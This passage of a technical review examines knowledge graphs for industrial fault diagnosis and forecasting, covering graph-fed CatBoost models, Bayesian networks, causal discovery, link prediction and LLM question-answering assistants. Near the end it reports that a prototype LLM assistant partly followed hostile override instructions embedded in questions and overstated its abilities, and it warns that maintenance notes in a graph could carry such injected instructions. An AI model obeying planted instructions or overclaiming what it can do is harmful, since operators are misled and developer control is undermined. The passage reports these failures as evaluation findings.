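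The graph for each product held the product's composition, such as the amounts of perfume and structurant (a thickening ingredient), and two kinds of expert knowledge: whether each measured viscosity lay within its proper range, and the phase of the slow reaction that continues in storage. Nobody knows the phase for certain until afterwards, so a separate model estimated it from the composition. There was one CatBoost model for each day, and its forecast became an input to the models for later days.

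The researchers trained the models on 349 experiments, tuned them on 86 and tested them on 112. The baseline used the same chain of CatBoost models, but with inputs that engineers had picked by hand and without the phases and ranges. The graph-fed model's error was 8.57% lower than the baseline's, averaged over 36 combinations of forecast day and number of measurements already taken. The reduction rose to 10.69% when the researchers supplied the true phases, but no one would have that information in practice.

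The average combines very different results for early and late forecasts. With no measurements, adding the graph cut the typical error (root mean square) for day 180 by 17.66%, from 90.2 to 74.3. With all seven earlier measurements, the graph-fed model's error was 11.69% higher, at 34.4 against 30.8. Taking the measurements reduced the error far more than adding the graph did. For scale, one product's last three readings before day 180 were 406, 390 and 366.

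Weyns and colleagues also repeated the test without the phases and ranges, and the average gain was still 7.11%. The table below averages their published percentages over all the days still to be forecast.

| Measurements already taken | Gain with the full graph | Gain without phases and ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 4 | −1.9% | −4.0% |
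| 5 | −0.4% | −5.5% |
| 6 | 4.4% | −5.6% |
| 7 | −11.7% | −29.5% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from forecasts made with no measurements or only one, and the phases and ranges made almost no difference to these forecasts. Process knowledge mainly reduced the losses later on, although Weyns and colleagues expected it to contribute most in the early stages. This is probably because the early estimate of the phase comes from the composition, which the model already has, whereas a range check on a real measurement adds new information.

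Weyns and colleagues suggest that the gain came from the detailed composition data in the graph, and another of their tests supports this. Removing the types of perfume cut the average gain from 8.57% to 4.91%, a larger drop than removing the phases and ranges caused. But the type of perfume is an ordinary recipe field, which a spreadsheet could hold as well as a graph. The baseline had only the inputs that engineers considered most important, and the researchers refer readers to unpublished work for its full description. The graph-fed model may therefore have performed better simply because it had more recipe data.

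Training the same trees on every recipe field in a plain table, with no graph, would show whether the accuracy depends on the graph. If the trees did as well, the graph would still be a convenient way to gather the data, but it would not be the reason for the accuracy.

The results suggest that a company using the method now should start with the graph-fed model and switch to the data-only model once several measurements are available, as Weyns and colleagues also propose.

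### Forecasting leftover acid and epoxy in a resin reactor

The second case is much closer to an operator's work. Allnex, a resin manufacturer, makes an epoxy resin by feeding acrylic acid to epoxy in a reaction that gives off heat and lasts six to eight hours. To decide when to stop feeding acid or whether to correct the batch, operators need to know how much of each ingredient remains. A laboratory can measure this, but the results take a while.

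The data came from 31 runs in a small reactor. Some used altered settings to imitate the variation and malfunctions of real production. Each run had an average of 353 readings, taken a minute apart, of 54 quantities such as temperatures, feed amounts and the mixture's absorption of near-infrared light. The graph added range checks, flags for abnormal readings and the output of a simplified simulation of the reaction. It averaged more than 41,000 triples per run, compared with at most a few hundred in the softener graphs.

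The models forecast both leftovers for each of the next 60 minutes, which took 120 CatBoost models. The researchers trained on 22 runs, tuned on three and tested on six. The graph-fed model's average error was 9.60% lower for acid and 10.82% lower for epoxy, which gives the overall improvement of 10.21% that the paper reports. Its errors also varied less. The results for the individual test runs are less reassuring:

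| Test run | Change in acid error | Change in epoxy error |
|---|---|---|
| EXP011 | 54.8% worse | 15.9% worse |
| EXP020 | 15.2% better | 11.5% better |
| EXP024 | 56.6% better | 25.4% better |
| EXP069 | 5.4% worse | 5.0% better |
| EXP070 | 6.3% better | 12.5% better |
| EXP904 | 39.6% better | 26.4% better |

The average gain for acid falls from 9.6% to 0.2% without EXP024 and rises to 22.5% without EXP011, so it is weak evidence about the next batch. The epoxy result is steadier, with improvement in five of six runs. But if the graph made no difference and each run were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least five of six runs would improve about one time in nine. At least four would improve, as they did for acid, about a third of the time.

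Averaging percentages also gives a large weight to runs where the baseline error was already small. Averaging the errors first yields a gain of 5.8% for acid and 9.4% for epoxy.

Weyns and colleagues argue that the many readings in each batch make up for the small number of batches. This is partly true, because the trees learn from thousands of examples of how the mixture changes from one minute to the next. But consecutive minutes of one batch are nearly the same, and a fault that affects a batch affects all of its readings. Judging how the model performs on a new batch therefore depends on the number of batches, which is six.

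The baseline lacked the simulation, the range checks and the flags, so this comparison has the same weakness as the softener test. A fairer baseline would have included the simulated values as ordinary columns.

Chemical engineers have long combined equations with machine learning without using a graph. Sobhani, Toliati and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid predictive modeling approach for catalyzed polymerization reactors*, did so for a pilot reactor at Allnex, with 44 experiments. A small neural network estimates the reaction rate and related coefficients, and mass-balance equations turn these into concentrations. The researchers report errors 84% and 86% lower for the two main ingredients in batches that had deviated far from their expected course. These figures are not comparable with the 10.21%, because simple equations fail on such batches and leave much more room for improvement. But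 both teams took their reaction equations from the same earlier work, so a direct comparison on shared data looks feasible. Equations work well for describing reaction rates, while a graph can also hold facts that no equation expresses, such as the order of steps in a recipe.

### Drawing the scores back onto the graph

Because every column is a path, the software can turn a SHAP score back into a picture. It computes a score for each column, discards paths that do not occur around the event in question, ranks the rest by size and shades them on the graph from light to dark green. For the last forecast of one softener, the five most important paths led to:

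- the previous viscosity reading, 366
- the reading before that, 390
- the reading before that, 406
- the amount of structurant, 0.5
- the amount of perfume oil, 1.701

For a forecast of epoxy one minute ahead, the three latest epoxy values came first, followed by a value from the simulation and one from an epoxy sample.

This design avoids the main weakness of attaching a graph to a finished black box, because each highlighted path was an input that the model could have used. However, the explanation is still not completely faithful. The trees treat the columns as separate numbers and do not follow the path, so the arrows explain what a column means but not how the model combined it with others. SHAP also has to split the credit among the three strongly correlated viscosity readings.

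Before training the resin model, the software replaced each reading with four summaries of a short time window, such as its last value and how much its slope varied. It also added the same summaries from each of the five preceding minutes, so one quantity became 24 columns. The published explanation gives a path and a value, such as "previous event → epoxy value → 0.228", but does not show which of the 24 columns mattered.

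An operator also couldn't see the direction of an effect. The ranking ignores whether a score is positive or negative, and the shading shows only how important a path was, though the sign would be easy to add. Someone adjusting a recipe wants to know whether more perfume oil raised or lowered the forecast, but would see only that the amount was important.

Weyns and colleagues present these explanations as a proof of concept and judged them qualitatively, finding that both examples matched their intuition. They did not run a trial with operators or test faithfulness by altering the highlighted inputs and checking how the forecast changed. Their examples also give some reason to doubt the practical value, since an operator hardly needs a graph to learn that the next epoxy value will resemble the last three. The explanations would be more useful for a forecast that departs from the recent trend,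 which neither example does.

### Letting the graph decide which tags to combine

A graph can also determine the model's structure. In a graph neural network for a plant, each tag is a node, and the network repeatedly updates each node's numbers by mixing in those of its neighbours. If the links come from the plant layout, the network mixes the reactor temperature with the coolant flow and not with a tag on the packaging line.

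Whether adding graph knowledge helps a predictive model depends on what the researchers compare it with. *Integrating Factual and Normative Industrial Knowledge via Constraint-Aware Graph Attention* (2026) describes a network that recommends machining plans for new parts. Its first recommendation scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the knowledge graph and 0.15 without it. The graph held the connections between parts and plans through shared materials, features and operations, so without it the network had almost no information to base a recommendation on. The comparison shows that the network needs this information, but not that a graph is the best way to supply it.

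Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues (2026), in *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, ran a much fairer test on data from SWaT, the water-treatment test plant. They trained the same networks with the plant's own links and with random links, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance:

| Network | Plant's links | Random links |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network, which uses the links as given | 0.79 | 0.82 |
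| Graph deviation network, which learns how much weight each link deserves | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The plant's links helped one network slightly and hurt the other slightly. Bello and colleagues still conclude from their wider comparison that graph networks improve detection. A study that compared a graph network using the plant's links with an ordinary network might therefore credit plant knowledge with a gain that random links provide just as well. The plant graph joined sensors that share a treatment stage or measure similar things but did not represent causes or directions, so a richer graph might have done better.

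Supplying the plant layout can also make a model easier to reuse at another plant. An ordinary soft sensor expects a fixed list of inputs, so engineers cannot move it to a plant with different instruments. *Transferring Graph Neural Networks for Soft Sensor Modeling using Process Topologies* (2025) reports a soft sensor for ammonia concentration that takes the plant layout as part of its input. The researchers trained it on data from one process and successfully transferred it to another with a different layout. For a company with several similar plants, being able to reuse a model could be more useful than a few percentage points of accuracy.

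Some networks start with every tag linked to every other and learn from data how much attention each link deserves. These learned links may not match the plant's real connections, so they could mislead an operator who reads them as a map of the plant. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they match on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The researchers trained a network on fault-free data only and compared its strongest links with 22 pairs of sensors that the process layout and control loops are known to connect. The network detected faults competitively, but its links did not recover all the pairs under any of several settings. The researchers think this is because the network is trained to reconstruct readings, and any two tags that rise and fall together help with that, whether or not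 a pipe or a controller joins them.

This agrees with what Klein and colleagues saw in their model factory when they let a network learn its own links. Ammar Khodja and colleagues conclude that engineers should build physical knowledge into the graph from the start. The evidence that this improves explanations is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. An operator who follows a learned link from the reactor temperature to an unrelated tag will lose time during an upset, even if the alarm was right.

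## Replacing the black box with a model that can be read

A program that reaches its diagnosis by following recorded causes can show the operator both the diagnosis and the reason for it. Engineers have four main ways to build such a program. The table shows what each one needs and what it might display when the invented reactor raises a high-temperature alarm.

| Design | What engineers supply | What the operator might see |
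|---|---|---|
| Rules and queries | Facts, limits and if–then rules | "Flow low and valve not following its setting: V-102 sticking" |
| Bayesian network | Causes and effects, with probabilities | "V-102 sticking: 27%" |
| Learned causal graph | Sensor history and a list of impossible links | "Temperature depends on coolant flow, which depends on valve position" |
| Link prediction | Many past faults with their recorded causes | A ranked list of likely causes, with V-102 at the top |

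### Rules and queries over the graph

For the reactor, an engineer might write the rule "if coolant flow is low and the valve's measured position differs from its setting, record V-102 as sticking". Software tests the rule against the latest readings and, if both conditions are met, returns the conclusion with those readings. The operator can check the conclusion against them, and the same readings always give the same answer.

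*Root cause analysis in the industrial domain using knowledge graphs* (2022), by Martinez-Gil and colleagues, applies this approach to power transformers, which change voltage on an electricity grid. Overheating and electrical faults release gases into a transformer's insulating oil, so engineers can diagnose these problems from an oil sample. The researchers report that their graph rules outperformed several machine-learning classifiers.

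The example code that Martinez-Gil published makes that result look less surprising. Its rules sort transformers into "failure" and "non-failure" using life expectation, a health index and power factor, an electrical measure of the insulation. A health index usually combines many measurements into one score, so much of the assessment is done before a rule tests it. The output is only a warning, and somebody still has to find the cause.

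The same code page lists "gas" as a subclass of "transformer", and hydrogen as a subclass of gas. Reasoning software would therefore conclude that every hydrogen reading is a transformer. Anyone who reads the list of classes can spot this mistake, but it would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

Rules are unreliable near their limits. With a low-flow limit of 12 cubic metres an hour, a reading of 11.9 triggers the rule and 12.1 does not, although the difference may be sensor noise. Udeh, Pirker and Prossegger (2026) write in *Characterizing the Moderate-Class Diagnostic Bottleneck in ML-Based Transformer Defect Diagnosis* that the fixed thresholds and ratios in standard rules for transformer gases can also become ambiguous when several kinds of fault overlap or gas levels are low. If two rules point to different causes, plain rules offer no way to rank the causes.

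### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network ranks causes by probability. Each condition has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. When a reading arrives, the software recalculates the probability of every other condition.

Suppose the reactor's coolant valve sticks on 2% of shifts. Coolant flow reads low on 90% of those shifts and on 5% of the others. If the flow is low now, the probability that the valve is sticking is:

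$$P(\text{sticking} \mid \text{low flow}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.27$$

An operator can follow this more easily by counting shifts. Out of 1,000 shifts, the valve sticks on 20, and 18 of those have low flow. Of the other 980, 49 have low flow for some other reason. The valve is therefore sticking on 18 of the 67 shifts with low flow, or about 27%, so low flow usually has another explanation. This figure is easy to confuse with the 90%, which is the share of shifts with a sticking valve that have low flow.

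The operator can check all three inputs against plant records. The last two columns show how the answer would change if an input were wrong.

| Input | Where to check it | Answer if the true figure is half | Answer if it is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks on 2% of shifts | Maintenance log for V-102 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Low flow on 90% of sticking shifts | FI-102 trend on those shifts | 0.16 | (impossible) |
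| Low flow on 5% of other shifts | FI-102 trend on all other shifts | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The 90% is the hardest figure to estimate. At three shifts a day, 1,000 shifts take most of a year and yield only 20 examples of a sticking valve. The maintenance log may also omit cases that cleared up before anyone looked.

Suppose the valve's measured position disagrees with its setting in 80% of sticking cases and 4% of others. If the operator sees this disagreement as well as low flow, the probability that the valve is sticking rises from 0.27 to 0.88. This calculation assumes the two signs are independent once the state of the valve is known. If one wiring fault can disturb both instruments, the network counts a single fault as two pieces of evidence.

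If the operator instead finds that the coolant pump has stopped, the low flow is no longer evidence that the valve is sticking, because the flow would be low whatever the valve was doing. The probability of sticking drops back to 0.02, provided that the pump and valve fail independently. An engineer using plain rules would have to think of this exception and write it down.

The probability tables are the main practical obstacle. A condition with ten possible causes, each present or absent, has 1,024 combinations, and a plant will have records for only a few of them. In *An ontology-driven bayesian network approach to fault diagnosis and correction in manufacturing*, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) filled the gaps from documents for a solenoid valve assembly line at the German automation company Festo. They used a failure analysis that ranks how often each cause occurs on a scale from 1 to 10.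 Software built the network's structure from an ontology and derived its probabilities from those ranks, fixed relationships and expert knowledge.

One causal chain in their data starts with clogged grease plugs. The line then dispenses grease incorrectly and leaves a bore partly ungreased. This damages the bore's surface, and the finished valve fails to switch. From the failed valve, the network can trace the fault back to the plugs and recommend cleaning them. Unlike most earlier networks of this kind, it includes corrective measures as well as causes.

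Wilhelm and colleagues tested the network on 25 sample faults with six types of question, such as the likeliest cause or the right repair. They report a success rate of 100%, which they equate with the judgement of highly experienced experts. That is encouraging, but a network with 90% accuracy would still get all 25 faults right about 7% of the time. The probabilities also remain partly subjective, because the ranks are estimates. The test did not involve operators under time pressure, unlike Amazu and colleagues' trial of a decision aid in a simulated formaldehyde plant.

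A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, such as the one between the reactor's temperature and its coolant valve. An engineer has to remove the loop, usually by giving each variable a separate node for each time step, which makes the network grow quickly.

### Causal graphs learned from sensor data

Algorithms that estimate causal links from recorded readings can add to what experts know, but unrecorded common causes make this difficult. A correlation also does not show which variable is the cause, and the number of possible graphs grows very rapidly with the number of variables. Expert knowledge helps by ruling out links before the algorithm starts.

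Wehner, Kertel and Wewerka (2024), in *Interactive and Intelligent Root Cause Analysis in Manufacturing with Causal Bayesian Networks*, used a causal Bayesian network to model an electric-vehicle production line. Their knowledge graph recorded the order of the stations, and software applied the rule that a measurement from a later step cannot affect one from an earlier step. Experts could also mark a variable as irrelevant or, as with air humidity, as unaffected by anything else on the line. In an example with six variables, these constraints cut the possible links from 30 to seven.

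The algorithm then models each variable as a sum of curves, one for each direct cause, plus noise. For the reactor, the result might be "temperature = a curve for coolant flow + a curve for stirring speed + noise". An engineer can plot each curve and judge whether it makes physical sense. But a sum of separate curves cannot represent a combined effect, such as low flow being far more dangerous when stirring is slow.

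The line had 53 stations and 1,683 sensor variables, and the test used one day of data for one product type. As the researchers raised the share of expert knowledge used from 25% to 100%, learning time fell by 79.0% and the number of learned links fell by 60.6%. They describe the lost links as spurious. Many probably were, but the constraints would remove true links just as readily if the recorded order were wrong, and the drop in the number of links does not show which kind were removed.

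They also tested a single expert correction on 100 random sets of eight variables. The average distance from a partly known true graph fell about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44. The standard deviation across sets was about 0.7, so if the two averages came from separate random sets, a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

A one-way ordering rule suits an assembly line, where a product moves from station to station. It suits a chemical plant less well, because recycled material and controllers carry effects back upstream. The rule also does not address hidden common causes within the permitted order. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) notes that standard algorithms can fail to find a fault when hidden causes make its effect impossible to calculate. It proposes calculating upper and lower bounds on each effect, so that the software can still rank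 every variable.

A simple search of a causal graph can identify possible root causes of a fault. A sensor is a possible root cause if it is abnormal and nothing upstream of it became abnormal earlier. In a 2025 simulation of a pick-and-place line with two robots and three conveyor belts, this search ranked the true cause first for an air leak in either gripper and for a change in part size. When one belt ran out of parts, the true cause was not in the top three. The search considers only sensors that a detector has already flagged, so it cannot find a cause that the detector missed. Four simulated faults are too few to show how often the detector would miss a cause.

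Results from a real factory are more modest. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Bosch is introducing at a plant in South Carolina, where 12 successive grinding operations shape oxygen sensors for cars. Expert rules allow a grinding setting to affect measurements at the same or a later stage, and a measurement to affect only those at later stages. The headline success rate of 98.73% measures whether the software planned and ran the right steps. In diagnosis, the system ranked a correct cause first for 44% of anomalies and in the top three for 73%. On average, it found 40% of the causes the researchers had marked.

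Even those figures use a loose standard, because the researchers marked the variables that changed when the anomaly occurred, and a variable can change without being the cause. An earlier system, *CausalTrace* (2025), scored far higher on a laboratory line that assembles model rockets, with an average precision of 94% over its top three suggestions. The anomalies there were missing rocket parts, which are probably much easier to trace than a slight error in a grinding angle.

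Speed is another limit. *Root-KGD* (2024) notes that most causal methods need long time series and therefore suit analysis after the event better than live diagnosis. Shyalika and colleagues report that a full run with five variables took about 53 seconds, and that the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables. That is fast enough for analyzing a batch of rejected parts, but slow for an operator during an alarm flood.

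### Link prediction

Link prediction treats a diagnosis as a missing link in the graph. The software takes an incomplete triple, such as "low coolant flow in batch B-31 *has root cause* ?", and ranks the entities that could complete it. It learns from faults with recorded causes, so it can suggest a cause that nobody has yet linked to this fault, as one of the embedding methods did on the model factory.

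Okazaki, Kaminishi and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines*, used a knowledge graph to apply knowledge from one production line to another. Each line had its own failure analysis in its own wording. A language model broke 1,213 records from 11 of these analyses into shared concepts such as "placement", "misalignment" and "chip", which produced a graph of 4,253 nodes and 9,341 links. A graph neural network then learned an embedding for each node.

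The score for a possible cause is the sum of how well its embedding fits the fault and how plausible its position in the process is. A cause in the same step as the fault gains 0.6, a cause two steps earlier gains about 0.29, and a cause in a later step loses 0.6. This discourages impossible causes during training but does not forbid them.

For the test, two expert operators on a pressure-sensor line listed every plausible cause of three common faults, between 10 and 23 for each. The researchers scored the software's top 20 suggestions from 0 to 1, with more credit for correct causes near the top.

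| Version | Ranking score | Correct causes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that retrieves similarly worded records | 0.450 | 4.3 |
| Graph network without shared concepts or process order | 0.559 | 4.7 |
| Full method, trained on the target line's records only | 0.610 | 5.3 |
| Full method without process order | 0.669 | 6.7 |
| Full method | 0.719 | 6.7 |

Most of the gain came from the shared concepts and the other lines' records, while process order improved only the lower half of the list. The test covered only three faults, though the method ranked highest on each. Some of its mistakes were obvious, such as putting "camera misalignment" first for a misplaced chip when that step has no camera.

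An operator who knows the line would dismiss that suggestion at once but could not find out why the software made it. The ranking comes from embeddings, so the model is close to a black box even though it is trained on readable records.

A path-based method starts at the fault and moves through the graph one link at a time, and the route it takes is the explanation. Wehner's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Explainable and Interactive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, adds a way for people to correct the method. The program shows two routes, the user picks the more plausible one, and the program learns to prefer similar routes.

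The industrial test used an assembly line for electric vehicle batteries, reduced to a graph of 375 nodes. The data contained almost no real faults, so the researchers planted 1,338 artificial links between faults and causes and shifted the affected sensor readings by two standard deviations. They also simulated the user with 120 choices based on predefined patterns of valid reasoning.

The software ranked the true cause first in 44% of test cases, averaged over ten runs. The mean reciprocal rank, which also gives partial credit for second and third places, was the same. So when the software did not rank the true cause first, it almost never ranked it second or third, and a longer list would have helped the operator little. Wehner did not compare the method with any other on this data.

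Three process experts and data specialists then saw a demonstration. They liked not having to write rules, and one said, "I just pick the path that makes more sense." But they noticed that somebody has to diagnose a new kind of fault by other means before the software can learn to recognise it.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Engineers often assume that a readable model must be less accurate, while advocates of such models reply that the loss is small or zero. Wehner's tests on small public graphs contain evidence for both views. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first.

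| Test graph | Three embedding methods | A method that learns readable rules | Wehner's path method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, longest chains of reasoning | 0.03–0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Family relations | 0.03–0.04 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Cities, states and countries | 0.01–0.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Countries with a planted false clue | 0.29–0.39 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

On the first three graphs, at least one readable method did far better than the embeddings. The gap may be smaller on other kinds of data, because doing well on these graphs depends on following chains of reasoning, which embeddings handle badly. Wehner's method also had an advantage over the others, because the simulated user's choices came from a list of valid reasoning patterns.

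In the last row, the readable method, a rule learner, scored worse than the embeddings. It relied heavily on a planted clue, a relation called "consumes pepper from", which pointed to each country's true continent during training but to a wrong one in the test. Its main rule placed each country on the continent it consumes pepper from. Readability did not prevent this error, but anybody who read the rule before use would have rejected it. The equivalent for the reactor would be a rule that diagnoses a sticking valve from warm cooling water.

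Bad rules can still score highly. The rule learner scored 0.99 on the graph of cities by exploiting an inconsistency in the data, in which some cities appeared to lie inside other cities.

A readable model probably loses little accuracy on known faults with a few clear signs. Transformer gases are a good example, because engineers have long understood the chemistry. *A causal reasoning approach for power transformer failure diagnosis* (2024) reports 95.8% accuracy on 96 historical samples, or four mistakes. Readable models also suit plants with few recorded faults, since an engineer can write down a cause that has happened only once.

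The assumption holds better when the answer depends on many weak signals. No expert could write rules for estimating the acid left in a resin batch from dozens of near-infrared readings, and a handful of thresholds would discard most of the information. Some researchers deliberately do without a causal graph. *PRIM* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated faults and ranks root causes in one pass, averaging over possible graphs instead of building one. This saves the time needed for a separate graph search, but operators have no causal path to check and engineers can't correct individual links.

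Most published comparisons do not show which model is better for a particular plant, because the competing models rarely receive the same information, as in the softener and resin tests. If the black box performed only slightly better with the same information, a plant could reasonably choose the readable model, since operators can overrule it for a stated reason. Engineers can also combine the two, for example by using a neural network to estimate the resin's acid content and giving that estimate to a Bayesian network as another piece of evidence.

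### When the graph is too big to read

The electric-vehicle line has 1,683 variables, with about 2.8 million possible directed links between them. Expert constraints and the learning algorithm remove nearly all of these links, but the rest still make a large diagram. When four process experts at a German car manufacturer tried the tool that Wehner and colleagues built, several found the graph too complex to explore freely.

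The experts had less trouble with a single fault. Each used the search box to find the faulty variable and its root-cause path, and thought the path plausible and easy to turn into an inspection. One spotted a variable in the wrong class and corrected it. But the experts pointed out that they did not know every variable on the line, and that each correction affects at most two nodes in a graph of thousands. After a correction, the tool needed 15 to 30 minutes to retrain before the effect was visible.

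A person who can read each link cannot necessarily follow the whole calculation. If every effect has three possible causes, tracing a fault back five steps gives 243 possible chains. A Bayesian network takes all of them into account, while the operator sees one or two. The displayed path is part of the actual reasoning, but the probability beside it may depend on chains that are not on the screen. Links missing from the model are even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen marks where they should be.

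A very large graph is no easier to read as a whole than a neural network, and both need a summary. But each link in the graph represents a claim about the plant that an engineer can test. The engineer can have someone check whether coolant flow really drops when valve V-102 sticks, and delete the link if it doesn't. A single weight in a neural network usually can't be tested this way.

The experts asked for a smaller display with only the variables relevant to the fault and the station each one belongs to. For the reactor, the screen could show the valve and its probability, the readings behind that probability, and the next most likely cause, so that the operator is reminded to check the agitator too.

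## Language models that answer questions from the graph

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can turn an operator's question into a search of the graph and the result into a few sentences, so the operator doesn't have to read a graph with thousands of links. On its own, a language model answers from patterns in its training text, which contains nothing about valve V-102, but it may still give a confident answer. Engineers therefore retrieve facts from the graph and send them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

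### Following links or writing a query

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, by Bayer and colleagues, describes a step-by-step search of the graph. The software first sends the language model the question and a list of the graph's classes. The model returns the relevant classes, then picks nodes to start from. The software looks up the facts attached to those nodes, and the model either requests more nodes or outputs a stop code to end the search. The search also ends when a request brings back nothing new, so it can't run forever. Finally, the model writes an answer from everything the software has collected.

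For the invented reactor and the question "Why is the reactor temperature high?", the exchange might go like this:

| Step | What the language model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose classes | Tag, equipment, condition, batch | Condition |
| Choose a starting node | The names of the recorded conditions | High reactor temperature |
| Round 1 | Low coolant flow causes it; slow stirring causes it; it can spoil batch B-17 | Low coolant flow, slow stirring |
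| Round 2 | Valve sticking causes low coolant flow; agitator A-1 can develop slow stirring | Valve sticking |
| Round 3 | Valve V-102 can develop valve sticking | Stop |

If the model stopped after round 1, its answer would give low coolant flow as the cause and would not mention the valve. Every statement in that answer would be true, so the operator could not tell from the wording that the search had ended too soon.

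The usual alternative is for the language model to write a database query, for example in SPARQL, the W3C's query language for RDF graphs. For the reactor, the query would request everything connected to "high reactor temperature" by a chain of *causes* links, and the database would return every match at once. But the model has to write the query before seeing the data. If it writes "leads to" where the graph has *causes*, the query returns nothing, just as it would for a fault with no recorded cause. If it reverses the direction of the link when asked what causes low coolant flow, the database returns high reactor temperature, an effect, as if it were the cause.

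Bayer and colleagues avoided generated queries because they saw them as a further source of error, but they did not test their own method against them. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, cite a system that checks and refines the queries it generates, but whose best benchmark accuracy was only 77%.

### Questions about a screw-placing robot

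Bayer and colleagues tried their method on a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Several machine-learning models predict whether a placement will succeed from the shape of the screw and the state of the arm. The graph mostly describes these models, and holds the datasets, tasks, trained models and explanations such as Shapley values. One question was which tasks depend on a dataset from September 2024. The prototype started at that dataset, moved to the models trained on it and arrived at the screw-placement task.

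The language model was GPT-4o, and the evaluation used 33 questions. Twenty people rated eight answers in the role of a developer and eight in the role of a worker, scoring helpfulness, clarity, structure and suitable length from 1 to 5. Most ratings were in the middle of the scale or above, and those given in the worker role varied more. The raters found some answers to complex questions too long and wanted a short summary before the details.

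All 20 raters were AI professionals, not factory workers. Even so, when they played the worker, they complained of unexplained technical terms. Bayer and colleagues had checked beforehand that the answers were correct, so the ratings measure only how well the text reads. Such ratings can be a poor guide to usefulness. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people found empty, placebo-like explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

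The stress test is more informative. It used 24 questions designed to provoke failures, and the researchers describe the patterns they saw but give no failure rates. The prototype usually corrected false premises and refused questions on clearly unrelated subjects. It also handled questions that linked several tasks, models and datasets.

The system did badly on ambiguous questions because it guessed at the meaning instead of asking for clarification. When asked "What task is easier?", it answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, partly because the graph connected no models to the picking task, though perhaps nobody had entered any. Similarly, if an operator asked such a system which valve is most reliable, it might name one that nobody has analysed.

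The prototype also overstated its abilities, offering help with actions it could not perform. Some questions contained hostile instructions meant to override the developers' instructions, and a few partly succeeded before the answer returned to the facts in the graph. This is a bigger risk in a plant whose graph includes text from maintenance notes, because the notes could contain a hostile instruction that the operator never typed.

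### Fixed queries at two gas power plants

Two gas power plants use the assistant that Fu and Gabriel built at the energy company GE Vernova. The plants' control networks have no connection to the internet, so the language model has to run on a single server at each site. Engineers use the assistant after a trip, the automatic emergency shutdown of a turbine, to find which conditions in the control logic could have caused it. Tracing those conditions by hand through block diagrams can take hours.

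The graph is a copy of the control logic. Its nodes are signals and function blocks, which each perform one operation, such as "and" or a comparison. The graph for one gas turbine controller has 58,644 nodes, and the graph for a whole plant with seven controllers has 221,406. Software builds the plant graph in under 30 seconds from a file that the engineering tool exports. The researchers had first used an AI model to read the diagrams from a 6,979-page PDF, but only about half of the connections it extracted were correct.

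An earlier version of the assistant used the language model to choose which searches to run and when to stop, as in the step-by-step search above. But the assistant supports only eight types of question, such as "what drives this signal?" or "what path connects these two?", so the researchers could write a fixed search for each one in advance. In the current version, simple rules or a single call to the language model assign the question to a type, fixed code runs the search, and the language model writes up the result. If a question fits none of the types, the assistant declines to answer. If a name is ambiguous, it lists the candidates, which helps when one block name occurs in more than 150 places.

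They compared the two versions on 40 questions, each run three times, with the same language model and the same graph:

| | Language model plans the search | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Slowest 5% of responses | over 108.6 s | over 12.7 s |
| Text processed per question (tokens) | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Overlap of retrieved nodes between runs | 0.61 | 1.00 |

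The last row matters most to an operator. Two people who asked the planning version the same question could receive different evidence, and it sometimes answered without searching the graph. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because software generated the questions from templates around a single alarm and another language model graded the answers. The fixed searches also had an advantage, since every question matched one of the eight question types they cover.

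In a replay of a real trip from October 2025, the assistant traced the protection signal back to a block that compares the commanded and measured positions of a compressor bleed valve. The graph lists only the possible causes of the trip, so a separate tool used the plant's recorded data to identify the actual one. The data showed that the valve had not moved when the command fell from 100 to 40, and its measured position stayed near 97.

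Because the graph copies the program that the controller runs, a path through it is a faithful explanation of the controller, but the language model's accompanying text is not guaranteed to be. In the published answer, the model described a signal called L14HT as a high-temperature condition and some inputs further back as tank levels. Such names usually follow a standard numbering in which 14 stands for a device that responds to speed, so both descriptions are probably guesses from the letters. The assistant shows the retrieved part of the graph next to the text, which gives an engineer a chance to notice such errors.

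Fu and Gabriel have no measurements of whether the assistant shortens investigations, because site rules prevent the plants from sending out usage data.

### Diagnoses that reach the language model ready-made

In other systems, ordinary software nearly finishes the diagnosis before giving it to the language model. In *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026) worked with test benches that connect a car's control unit to a simulated vehicle. Engineers inject a fault, and the software has to find where it entered.

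The software compares each signal with a healthy run and scores it by how abnormal it is and when it first became so. The graph records which signals belong directly to each possible fault location and which react only later, as the effect spreads. Direct signals count more toward a location's score. The software sends all of this to the language model, along with a ranked list of locations and similar past cases, and the model returns its own ranking with a written explanation.

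Five language models judged short windows cut from the recordings. The best two ranked the right location first in 90% of windows for a petrol engine and 94% for an electric vehicle. In a larger test on 60 engine windows, one of those two reached 83%. With the windows of each recording combined, it found the right location in all 13 recordings.

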